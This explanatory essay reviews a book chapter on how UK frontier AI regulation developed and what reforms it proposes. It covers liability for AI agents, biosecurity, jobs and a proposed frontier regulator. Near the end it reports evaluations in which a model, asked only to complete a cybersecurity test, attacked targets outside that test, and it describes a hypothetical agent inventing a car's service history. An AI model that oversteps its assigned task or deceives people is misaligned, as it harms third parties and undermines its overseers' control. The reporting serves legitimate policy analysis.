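# Oliver Ritchie on the UK's approach to regulating frontier AI

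## Who is Oliver Ritchie, and how does he say UK AI policy developed?

Oliver Ritchie is a former official of the UK Treasury, the country's finance ministry, who now works on AI policy. With Markus Anderljung and Tom Rachman, he wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a book chapter on how UK AI policy developed and what the government should do next. Their main historical claim is that the UK led other countries on AI safety but passed no binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced models. It hosted the first international summit on AI safety and set up the first state institute to test AI models. They place the UK between the EU, which they consider more cautious, and the US, which they consider less willing to deal with risks.

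### Ritchie, his co-authors and the book

Ritchie worked at the Treasury from September 2016 to December 2022, according to The Org's profile, *Oliver Ritchie*. He advised ministers on subjects including tax reform, corruption and decarbonisation. During the pandemic he led the team that briefed the Chancellor, the finance minister, on economic and scientific news about Covid-19, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile, *Oliver Ritchie*. He later spent about a year at the Forethought Foundation, which supported academic research on global priorities. In May 2024 he became a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. He then became a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He is now UK policy lead at the Future of Life Institute, the post he held when he gave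 an interview to the London Futurists podcast.

Anderljung shares first authorship with Ritchie and leads research at GovAI. According to GovAI's profile, *Markus Anderljung*, he advised on the UK's regulatory approach to AI while on secondment to the Cabinet Office, a central government department. The authors do not mention the secondment in their history. He has also served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Rachman is a London author and journalist who, according to UnHerd's *Tom Rachman* page, studied AI as a fellow of the Future Impact Group.

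The text they posted in July 2025 is a preprint from before the publisher's editing or any peer review, so the printed wording may differ. The book is *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution: Challenges and Opportunities*, which Max Rangeley, who runs an economics think tank, and Nicholas Fairfax, a member of the House of Lords, edited for Springer. It came out on 6 June 2026, according to jpc's listing. Ritchie's contribution is chapter 7, which is free to read under an open licence. It sits between a chapter on the EU's AI Act by the MEP Axel Voss and one on US regulation by Lee Tiedrich. Schweitzer Online's contents list names Ritchie as the chapter's only author.

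*From Turing to Tomorrow* appears to be the only work that Ritchie published with GovAI. It has its own page on GovAI's website, but GovAI's profile of him, *Oliver Ritchie*, which has a 2024 copyright line, lists no publications.

### Ethics first, 2016 to 2018

The authors trace the science back to Charles Babbage and Alan Turing, but they begin their account of regulation in October 2016, when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published a report on robotics and AI. The MPs worried about bias in AI systems and wanted people to scrutinise the systems carefully. They did not ask for new law, because they thought further study should come first. The Royal Society, the UK's academy of sciences, took a similar position in April 2017. It opposed a single set of rules for all AI but accepted that some uses might merit restriction.

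More drastic warnings had already appeared in 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking said that AI could end the human race and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a book on the danger. Ritchie and colleagues write that in these years a small safety movement discussed severe harm from future systems, while legislators separately discussed unfair results from systems already in use. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI wrote that it had considered superintelligent machines but believed the real risks and opportunities to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The committee judged existing regulation sufficient and recommended a voluntary code, under which technology companies would tell users when they relied on AI for significant or sensitive decisions.

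Theresa May's government held much the same view. Its 2017 Industrial Strategy promised world leadership in the safe and ethical use of AI and offered "agile" regulation, but contained no AI-specific rules. In 2018 ministers set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to encourage responsible uses. So the first reason for putting off regulation was that almost nobody in Westminster saw a gap in the law. One idea from the Lords committee's report did last. The committee proposed a global summit on the ethics of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019.

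### The "pro-innovation" turn, 2019 to 2022

The 2016 vote to leave the EU had made it possible for British rules to diverge from European ones, and Boris Johnson, who replaced May in July 2019, wanted to use that freedom. In a speech to the United Nations a few months later, he asked whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but Ritchie and colleagues note that no policy followed directly. In July 2021 the government published a plan for digital regulation, in which the technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, presented Brexit as a chance to set a "pro-innovation" path for others to follow. The argument for restraint was now economic. Ministers conceded in the same plan that many digital businesses were operating without suitable guardrails, so they were not claiming that existing law covered everything.

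The National AI Strategy of September 2021 applied the approach to AI. The government set out a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower" and said that it preferred, for the time being, to keep regulating AI at the point of use, through rules on what people and firms do with it. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans answers to the financial regulator for those decisions, just as it would if a clerk had made them, and the company that trained the model has no special duties. The government promised to review two alternatives, removing some existing rules or writing new ones for all sectors at once. Near the end of the strategy, it also proposed future work on catastrophic risks, which had hardly featured in official policy until then.

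Ministers set out the details in a July 2022 policy paper. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), existing regulators would apply six principles flexibly, through guidance, codes of practice and sandboxes (supervised trials of new products), and there would be no central AI regulator. This is the sector-based approach. Its cross-sector principles were general aims that regulators were to pursue without any new legal duty to do so. Regulators were to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones, and to try guidance or voluntary measures before imposing burdens. Ritchie and colleagues identify one sentence in the paper as the core of the policy: "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". The government acknowledged drawbacks, such as inconsistency between sectors, but had little time to deal with them because Johnson resigned that summer and Liz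 Truss lasted 49 days as prime minister.

### ChatGPT and the white paper

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak took office, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. Its generality mattered most to regulators. Earlier systems mostly did one job, such as recommending posts or playing a board game, so a rule about that job largely covered the system. ChatGPT could draft contracts, write code and answer medical questions, so a single model could fall within the remit of every regulator in the country, though none was responsible for the model itself.

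Sunak's government published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, keeping the existing approach but reducing the six principles to five. In the foreword, the government said it would focus on the context in which people deploy AI rather than target specific technologies, since a heavy-handed approach could stifle innovation and slow adoption. Ministers recognised that foundation models, meaning large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, might not fit the scheme, but they called specific rules for them "premature". According to the law firm Walker Morris (2023), ministers also made large language models a core focus of the government's monitoring, which the chapter does not mention. Ritchie and colleagues connect the government's approach with the state of the economy. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, was reporting weak productivity growth,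 stagnant investment and persistently high inflation, and Sunak was looking to technology for growth.

Outside accounts support the main point, that the white paper continued an older policy. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, also describe it as continuing a sector-led approach. They thought this approach could produce rules well suited to each context, but had reservations about central government's direction. The Institute for Government, in *Artificial intelligence*, called the government "tentative" on general-purpose AI and noted that the principles had no statutory basis.

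In the same month the Future of Life Institute, where Ritchie now works, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training runs larger than that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories also wanted new regulatory authorities and rules on liability for harm. In the Commons, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter and argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 Lords committee, said more bluntly that the white paper amounted to "toothless exhortation" and that the government had failed altogether to regulate AI development in areas where no regulator existed.

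### Frontier AI, Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a second public statement, published on 30 May 2023, which said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three met Sunak that month, discussed existential risk with him and argued that the UK could lead an international summit. Companies that a future regulator would have to oversee were now supporting the Lords committee's 2018 idea. In June Sunak announced that the summit would take place in November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had used some of the first electronic computers.

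Over the same months, the new idea of model-level regulation gained support among policy researchers. It puts duties on the companies that develop and release AI models, such as a duty to test for dangerous abilities before release. Its supporters did not want to burden every AI firm, so they aimed it at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models might be identified by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating point operations (FLOP). The compute used to train the leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and only a handful of companies could keep up. Critics replied that such rules would centralise power and direct attention to speculative dangers. The UK did not adopt model-level regulation, but EU legislators included a version of it in the AI Act, adding a category of models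 with "systemic risk" that at first covered those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The phrase "frontier AI regulation" and the chapter's definition of frontier AI, models with dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", come from a 2023 paper whose lead author is Anderljung. The citation shows this, but the text doesn't mention that Anderljung, who is also one of the chapter's authors, helped to launch the proposal whose spread it describes. The idea did spread. Four leading US developers founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and the UK government renamed its AI taskforce after the term. For the summit, the government defined frontier AI slightly differently, as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, according to its *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). Unlike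 Anderljung's definition, this one can include models without dangerous capabilities.

Ministers gave that taskforce £100 million in 2023 as a growth measure, to secure British capability in foundation models and encourage their adoption. In June they turned its focus to safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the pause letter, in charge. At the time of the summit they made it a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was the first of its kind in the world. Its task was to test advanced models so that neither the UK nor "humanity" would be surprised by what they could do. AISI evaluates models, to which companies have given it access voluntarily, but it is not a regulator.

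Ritchie and colleagues speak highly of AISI, but this part of their account needs some care. Their main source for this praise is Jack Clark, who said the institute worked at the speed of a start-up. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests. GovAI also has ties to AISI. The two organisations ran a conference together in California in November 2024, which Ritchie and colleagues report, and alumni of GovAI's programmes have gone on to work at the institute, according to GovAI's annual report for 2025. These connections don't make the praise wrong, and the claim that AISI was first and had more money than its American and European counterparts doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of its work. But the chapter contains no outside assessment of how good AISI's tests were.

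Shortly before the summit, Sunak explained at the Royal Society why he would still not legislate. He accepted that the only people testing frontier models were the ones making them, and that the state should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But he said that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Sunak took the danger seriously, unlike the Lords committee, which in 2018 had thought it too remote to drive policy.

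The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Some Conservatives had opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team believed an agreement without China would mean much less, and the Chinese and American delegations both endorsed the text. Governments and developers also agreed to work together on testing models, to commission a regular scientific report on AI risk and to meet again. The chapter puts attendance at 27 countries in one passage but refers to 29 signatories in another. The UK government counts 28 countries and the EU, which matches the second figure. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, complained that Sunak had warned the public of grave dangers but declined to act on them. Kyle called for binding requirements on the developers.

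### From "premature" to "ultimately"

The UK government presented its response to the white paper consultation to Parliament on 6 February 2024. Ritchie and colleagues write that ministers accepted at this point that binding requirements on highly capable general-purpose systems "might become necessary". Ministers were firmer than that in the response, writing that the challenges of AI "will ultimately require legislative action in every country" and setting out a case for binding requirements on the small number of organisations that develop the most capable general-purpose systems. Later in the chapter, Ritchie and colleagues describe the response more closely, writing that Sunak's government accepted that such regulation would likely be needed one day.

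The government did not set a date for legislation, saying only that it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". It argued that rules made before the risks were properly understood could lose the country some of the benefits of AI and leave it unable to adapt quickly as new risks appeared. In the meantime it gave regulators £10 million to build up their expertise and asked some of them to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. In the foreword, ministers cited the support of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as a recommendation for the UK's approach, though companies facing only voluntary measures had an obvious reason to be content. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, accepted that hasty rules might become outdated, but warned that delay would leave existing harms unaddressed, let other countries set the terms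 and leave businesses unsure what to expect.

These two positions differ on how a government comes to understand a technology well enough to regulate it. Under Sunak's approach, AISI would do the testing first and legislation would follow. But the response included no test result or level of capability that would show the government understood enough to legislate, so ministers could delay for as long as they chose.

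In May 2024 the UK co-chaired a second summit, in Seoul, where companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu AI signed another voluntary agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to write and follow a safety framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. This largely confirmed existing practice at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had such frameworks, but was new for other signatories. China did not sign the governments' declaration at Seoul, although it had endorsed the one at Bletchley. Ritchie and his colleagues consider the company commitments the summit's most significant result, and later use them as a starting point for the rules they propose. No one had the power under British law to enforce the commitments, and Labour went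 into the general election that July promising to make the duties of frontier developers binding.

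## Where does the chapter keep regulation by sector, and what would it change?

Labour's promise applied to a handful of companies. For almost everyone else who builds or uses AI, Ritchie and colleagues would leave existing regulators in charge and fix the laws they apply. They want separate rules for frontier developers but do not propose a British version of the EU's AI Act. Where AI causes the same legal problem in many sectors, they prefer one general rule to a long series of amendments.

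### What existing regulators do well, and where they fall short

The main argument for the sector-based approach is that the danger of an AI system depends on its use. A program that helps doctors diagnose cancer deserves far more scrutiny than one that plans deliveries, even if the two work in similar ways. A health regulator also already knows how to judge medical evidence. Roberts and colleagues made this case in 2023 and added that regulators can act without waiting for Parliament. For example, the College of Policing issued national guidance on how forces in England and Wales should use live facial recognition while complying with data protection and human rights law. Ministers also wanted to spare businesses the cost of new legal duties.

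Roberts and colleagues point out that guidance is only as strong as the law behind it. Regulators also moved at very different speeds. The data protection regulator produced a guide to auditing AI in 2019, while the equalities regulator published nothing on AI between 2018 and 2021.

Ministers had acknowledged inconsistency between sectors, and Ritchie and colleagues also record an official concern that overlapping mandates would burden firms. A lender that scores applicants with AI may have to satisfy the financial, data protection and equalities regulators, which each define fairness differently. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found that regulators lacked AI expertise, coordinated poorly and were short of resources. Four regulators had already formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to share good practice and avoid duplication.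 But a forum of regulators can't do much about a problem outside all its members' remits. Misleading political content made with AI, for example, might fall to Ofcom, the communications regulator, or to the Electoral Commission, or to neither.

The approach also depends on regulators being free to use their own judgement. In January 2025 the government replaced the head of the Competition and Markets Authority because it thought the regulator's plans to promote growth were too weak. Ritchie and colleagues report this as a sign of Labour's priorities. Roberts and colleagues had warned about this kind of pressure when the Conservatives were in power. They argued that a push to weaken checks in the name of innovation would undermine regulation by sector.

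Roberts and colleagues also raise a constitutional difficulty. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control much of their own health and education policy, while Westminster controls data protection for the whole country. Westminster would therefore have to base a general AI law on powers it has kept, win the consent of the devolved governments, or break the convention of seeking that consent. This matters for the chapter because several of its proposals cut across sectors.

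More recent evidence suggests that businesses are unsure what the rules require. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (2026), International Monetary Fund economists Bellon, Deb and colleagues name regulatory uncertainty as one of the bottlenecks for AI in Britain. They conclude that the most pressing tasks are to clarify the rules and train more people in AI skills. In their model, halving regulatory constraints and expanding the supply of skills would together increase the output gains from AI by two thirds.

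That figure combines two reforms, and the regulations that the economists discuss include occupational licensing and privacy law, which long predate modern AI, so it does not estimate what AI-specific rules would cost. In the same study, 34 percent of UK businesses used AI in mid-2025, compared with 37 percent in the EU and 36 percent in the US. The UK's lighter approach had therefore not produced a visible lead in adoption, although most duties under the EU's AI Act had yet to take effect. On the whole, this evidence favours the chapter's position of keeping the regulators and making the law clearer.

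### AI agents

Agents, which Ritchie and colleagues define as AI systems that act autonomously in pursuit of a goal, are the hardest case for existing law. A chatbot shows a programmer code to copy, whereas a software agent changes the project's files itself, runs the program, identifies errors and tries again. Regulation at the point of use assumes that some person or firm is responsible for the use, which can be hard to establish with an agent.

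Suppose a man asks an agent to sell his old car for the best price it can get. The agent invents a full service history, and a buyer pays £2,000 too much. To convict someone under the Fraud Act, a prosecutor would have to show that the person dishonestly made a false statement, knew that it was or might be untrue, and meant to gain by it. The owner never saw the statement, and he neither intended nor expected a lie. The developer didn't know the car existed, and the agent can't be prosecuted because it is not a legal person. If a human seller had done the same thing, it would plainly have been fraud, but here possibly no one has committed an offence. The buyer may still be able to sue for the money, since civil claims do not always depend on what a seller knew.

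Under UK law, liability often depends on what a person expected, knew or intended. Someone who deploys an AI agent may not know what it will do, and may lack information that the agent has. Ritchie and colleagues warn that this could create an accountability loophole. Parliament could close it by amending the Fraud Act, the Computer Misuse Act and dozens of other statutes to specify how each applies to autonomous systems. Ritchie and colleagues would rather have one clear principle for criminal liability whenever an agent is involved in a crime. That seems right, because piecemeal amendment would be slow, might treat fraud differently from hacking for no good reason, and would leave gaps wherever drafters overlooked a statute.

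The chapter does not say what the principle should be, though it suggests giving responsibilities or liabilities to the people who deploy agents or to those who develop them. Making the car's owner answer for everything his agent does would close the loophole, but it would also punish him for a lie he had no reason to expect, while making him liable only for what he foresaw would leave the loophole open. A duty of reasonable care would fall between the two, and a court could ask whether he chose a product with sensible safeguards or checked the advertisement before it went live. But a general principle would still need somebody to decide what counts as reasonable care when an agent sells a car, manages a pension or books a medical appointment, and sector regulators are the obvious candidates.

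Deciding how much responsibility the developer should bear is just as difficult, because a developer can train an agent not to deceive people but can't supervise every sale. Ministers conceded in the 2023 white paper, as Roberts and colleagues note, that they did not yet know how to divide responsibility between the companies in an AI supply chain. Scotland also has its own criminal law, including its own law of fraud, so a single principle for the whole UK would need Scottish agreement or a parallel Scottish law.

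Liability rules work after the harm is done, and agents could do harm on a large scale. An agent no better than a human at a single scam call could still make thousands at once, more than an enforcement body could follow up. Studies from 2024 already showed agents automating some scam calls and parts of cyberattacks, and those studies understate what agents can do now. The chapter therefore suggests that government consider requiring explicit human approval for certain types of action. It also suggests identification systems for agents that trade or make phone calls, so that investigators could trace harmful calls more easily.

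Some problems could arise even if every agent behaved well. Agents could make it easy for consumers to switch to better deals, which could destabilise businesses that rely on customers staying put. A bank, for instance, may fund long-term loans with savings that its customers rarely move. The chapter would leave such problems to existing regulators, who should watch for them and respond sector by sector. It also raises the possibility of requiring agents to act in their user's best interests, much as lawyers and doctors must act for their clients and patients.

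### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI models trained on large amounts of biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structure of molecules and how they interact. Such tools already help researchers develop vaccines and cancer treatments. Some experts fear they could also help an attacker identify new viruses capable of causing a pandemic. Making a virus has become easier too, because people can order DNA by post and build some viruses without a physical sample.

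Government could restrict the most dangerous tools by identifying them, requiring a risk assessment and giving full access only to researchers with relevant expertise. Ritchie and colleagues see serious obstacles to this. The same tool often serves both medicine and weapons research, and scientists release many of these tools openly so that others can build on them. An access rule can do little about copies people have already downloaded. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that governments might do better to start with risk assessments based on the published literature and voluntary guidelines written with industry.

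They put more weight on defences that work whichever tool an attacker has used. An attacker with a design still needs the DNA, so stricter controls on ordering, making and selling custom sequences could stop the project at that stage. If that fails, metagenomic sequencing could give early warning. It reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water, so it can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Vaccines that work against many related viruses, and stockpiles of better protective equipment, would limit the damage from an outbreak.

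These measures complement one another, which is a strength of the proposal. A DNA supplier that checks orders only against a list of known pathogens could miss a newly designed one, but sequencing might still detect it later. The defences would also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so the money would not be wasted if the AI risk turned out to be small. But most of the measures are public spending programmes rather than regulation, and the authors do not estimate their cost or say which body should run them.

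### Adoption, deepfakes, copyright and discrimination

Most existing regulations were not written with AI in mind, and some may block useful products by accident. The authors would expand regulatory sandboxes, which also give regulators practical experience with the technology. They support the Regulatory Innovation Office, which Labour set up in October 2024 to speed up approvals, and suggest that regulators could be required to report each year on how they have enabled innovation and growth. This requirement could add to the political pressure on regulators unless they also report on the harm they prevent.

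The public sector matters most here because government directs about 45 percent of spending in the economy and has few other ways to improve services. Labour had promised not to raise taxes on working people, its fiscal rules limited borrowing, and earlier efficiency drives had made many of the easy savings. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, predicted that AI could save up to £40 billion a year.

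The chapter supports new criminal penalties for deepfakes. In early 2025 it was illegal to share a sexually explicit deepfake of someone without consent, but not to create one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made creating one an offence too. Voice cloning is harder to deal with, because a caller can imitate someone without clearly breaking the laws on fraud or identity theft.

Ritchie and colleagues are cautious about labelling AI content in general. Developers can attach a label to a file's metadata, but anyone can delete it. Watermarks inside the image or sound are harder to remove, but it is unclear whether they would be reliable if everyone used them. Ritchie and colleagues therefore ask government only to explore whether it could require watermarks in some areas, such as photorealistic images. They think government could act sooner on authenticating genuine material. If official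 announcements carried cryptographic signatures, it would not matter much that people could remove them, as long as the signatures were hard to forge.

Ritchie and colleagues are less hopeful about copyright. AI companies probably cannot lawfully copy protected works in the UK to train commercial models without a licence from each owner, which is impractical at the scale they need. But they can train in a country that allows the copying and then offer the model to British customers, so a strict British rule may drive training abroad without protecting British artists. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, tried to prevent this with an amendment to the 2025 data bill that would have made every AI model marketed in the UK comply with UK copyright law, including during training. The Lords voted for it repeatedly, but the Commons rejected it each time and the Lords eventually gave way. Ritchie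 and colleagues recommend that developers disclose what data they use, and that government support an easy system for licensing works in bulk. They admit these steps are unlikely to settle the dispute, since many creative workers fear losing their jobs whether or not anyone pays for the training data.

For discrimination, the chapter proposes updating existing equality law instead of writing a separate code for AI. A mortgage algorithm might never use an applicant's ethnicity but still rely on a combination of details that closely tracks it. The chapter raises the concern that discriminatory intent would be harder to prove than with a human lender. Intent matters less here than the chapter implies, because the Equality Act also covers indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage whatever the motive. The bigger obstacle for a rejected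 applicant is finding out how the algorithm treated other people. The chapter is more convincing on the question of who should be liable, the developer or the firm that uses the system. It cites a Trades Union Congress concern that workers could be blamed when their employer's software discriminates in ways they could neither predict nor control.

### Jobs and the public finances

Ritchie and colleagues consider mass unemployment possible but uncertain. Past automation eventually created at least as many jobs as it destroyed, but AI could affect more kinds of work and spread faster. Even when the economy gains overall, people who lose their jobs often suffer lasting damage to their earnings and mental health. The chapter's authors doubt that regulation to halt automation is the best answer. They would have government track which occupations are changing, teach people to use AI, reconsider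 taxes and benefits, and build systems that could expand quickly if many people lost work at once. They also mention AI Growth Bonds, a proposal to raise money for AI innovation in the UK and build up a fund for workers displaced by automation.

Ritchie has since turned to how the state would pay for such support. According to London Futurists, he wrote a paper, "The Fiscal Challenge of Advanced AI", and summarised it in a post, "Can we afford to support workers whose jobs are displaced by AI?" In the post's opening lines, which appear on Reletter's *Return on Intelligence* page, he calls the early trends "worrying" and notes that some economists already see a link between falling employment and exposure to AI.

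His question is difficult because displacement affects both government revenue and spending. A worker who loses a job stops paying income tax and may start claiming benefits. The employer's profits may rise, but most rich countries tax income from capital much more lightly than income from work, as *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues) explains. The economy can therefore grow while tax revenue stagnates or falls.

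*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) expresses this as an equation for the government's deficit before interest payments. If spending is unchanged, the deficit grows by the fall in labour's share of national output multiplied by the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital. Suppose, for illustration, that the state collects 35 percent of labour income and 20 percent of capital income. If labour's share then falls by ten percentage points, the deficit rises by 1.5 percent of output. Cheaper public services could offset some of that, which is one reason the hopes expressed in the chapter for AI in government matter. In the model's scenarios, which assume that automating a task at first saves 20 percent of its cost, almost all of the increase in the deficit comes from lost tax revenue.

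Price and Suresh (2026) reached a similar conclusion for the US in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They simulated the replacement of all human labour and, separately, of 10 percent of the workforce. They found that higher company profits would not fully make up for lost taxes on work unless the US raised its corporate tax rates significantly. Losing highly paid jobs would reduce revenue most, because those workers pay so much of the tax.

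Britain has a further problem, since the leading AI companies are mostly foreign. If a British firm replaces its accountants with a subscription to an American model, some of the money it used to spend on wages goes abroad, where the UK may struggle to tax it. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, has considered a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. But The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) quotes its warning that a UK tax without international agreement could put British firms at a disadvantage, and that Britain would struggle to make foreign companies submit to continuous audits. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect consumption taxes to become the main form of taxation if labour income largely disappears. Those might suit Britain better, because the government can collect them where the customer lives.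 Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on capital to matter most in a later stage, when AI systems themselves dominate the economy.

Not all economists expect work to disappear. The Resolution Foundation's *Thunder over Westminster* summarises Brian Albrecht's argument against comparing workers to horses, whose numbers in the US fell from 27 million in 1920 to 3 million by 1960. He argues that people, unlike horses, can change jobs, and that demand for labour would collapse only if all the money firms saved on wages went to products made without human work at any point in the supply chain. In the twentieth century, as goods became cheaper, people instead spent more on services that needed a lot of labour. Bellon and colleagues report that nearly two thirds of UK workers are in occupations exposed to AI, but that in more than half of those jobs AI is more likely to raise workers' productivity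 than to replace them.

Albrecht's argument is good evidence against a total collapse in employment, but it is less reassuring for a finance ministry, because accountants who become carers still have jobs but probably pay less tax. The range of plausible outcomes is also wide. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) works through four scenarios for the US, and in the first, AI raises everyone's income by the same proportion, according to World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*.

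Ritchie's case for preparing holds even if the worst of these outcomes are unlikely. In another post he writes that officials and ministers in a crisis tend to grab the best idea "already on the shelf", which he saw happen in government. He argues that the country "can, and must, do better" for displaced workers than retraining or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone regardless of need).

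## How would the chapter's regulator for frontier AI work?

Ritchie and colleagues want a new regulator only for the companies that train the most capable models. It would be an independent body with powers to supervise these companies and take enforcement action, and AISI would advise it from outside. The chapter sets out the design in little more than a page and leaves some of the hardest choices to whoever drafts the law.

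### Why regulate developers as well as users?

A developer knows more about its model than any customer does. It knows what went into the model and can study it before release, whereas a hospital that rents access sees only the answers. It can also fix problems in ways its customers can't, such as changing the training data or training the model to refuse harmful requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company credits new training techniques, which no customer could have applied. But GPT-6 Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI designed and graded the test itself.

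Ritchie and colleagues also make what they call a more speculative argument, that if thousands of firms build on the same few models, a fault in one model could affect them all at once. Regulators supervise the largest banks directly for a similar reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports part of this, finding that a small number of organisations increasingly account for the most advanced systems and that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. The argument depends on how hard switching models turns out to be, because a business that can switch in an afternoon is less exposed than the depositors of a failing bank.

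### How dangerous are frontier models now?

Ritchie and colleagues had modest evidence to work with in early 2025. Studies suggested that GPT-4-level models could slightly help a lay person carry out a biological attack but could not help an expert. OpenAI rated two later models, o1 and o3, as "medium" risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For weapons, "medium" meant that a model gave existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. Ritchie and colleagues expected models to advance at least as much again by the time Parliament passed a law as they had from GPT-4 to o3.

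Models have since advanced a long way, most visibly in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both Astra models, made by OpenAI, broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’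 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI nevertheless gave GPT-6 Astra its top cyber rating, "Critical". A model qualifies for this rating if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

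The authors also worried that advanced systems would be harder to control, and there is some newer evidence on this too. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers asked GPT-6 Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. It also attacked targets outside the evaluation, and did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Everything took place in simulation, again without the safeguards that normally block such activity.

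The 2025 ratings and 2026 tests measure different things, so they don't show how much more a current model would help someone build a biological weapon. But the case for treating frontier models as a special risk for hacking is far stronger than when the authors made it. AISI could publish its findings, but it had no power to make OpenAI act on them.

### Which models would the rules cover?

Ritchie and colleagues would begin with training compute, which they consider the simplest measure. A developer can calculate it in advance from the number of chips it plans to use and how long it will run them, but nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists. They suggest either a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP or a moving one that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model at the time.

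Which option is stricter depends on how much compute the largest model took to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The moving threshold would then be a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁵, and would cover more models than the fixed one. If someone trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the moving threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶ and cover fewer models than the fixed one. The two thresholds would be equal if the largest model took 10²⁷ FLOP.

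A list of models that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 shows how the two thresholds differ in practice. The largest model was Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceeded the fixed threshold, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Six of the models with a numerical estimate exceeded the moving threshold, a tenth of Grok-3's compute. One of the six was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in 2023, so the moving threshold would have covered at least one model that newer ones had long overtaken.

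The best available figure for the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP today is a projection. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 10 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range for 2027 of 10 to 80. It counts only notable models and treats all versions built on one training run as a single model. Grok-3 was the first model to pass the threshold, in February 2025. The chapter could be read to mean that no released model had yet reached 10²⁶ FLOP. If that was the intended meaning, it was out of date when the chapter was posted in July.

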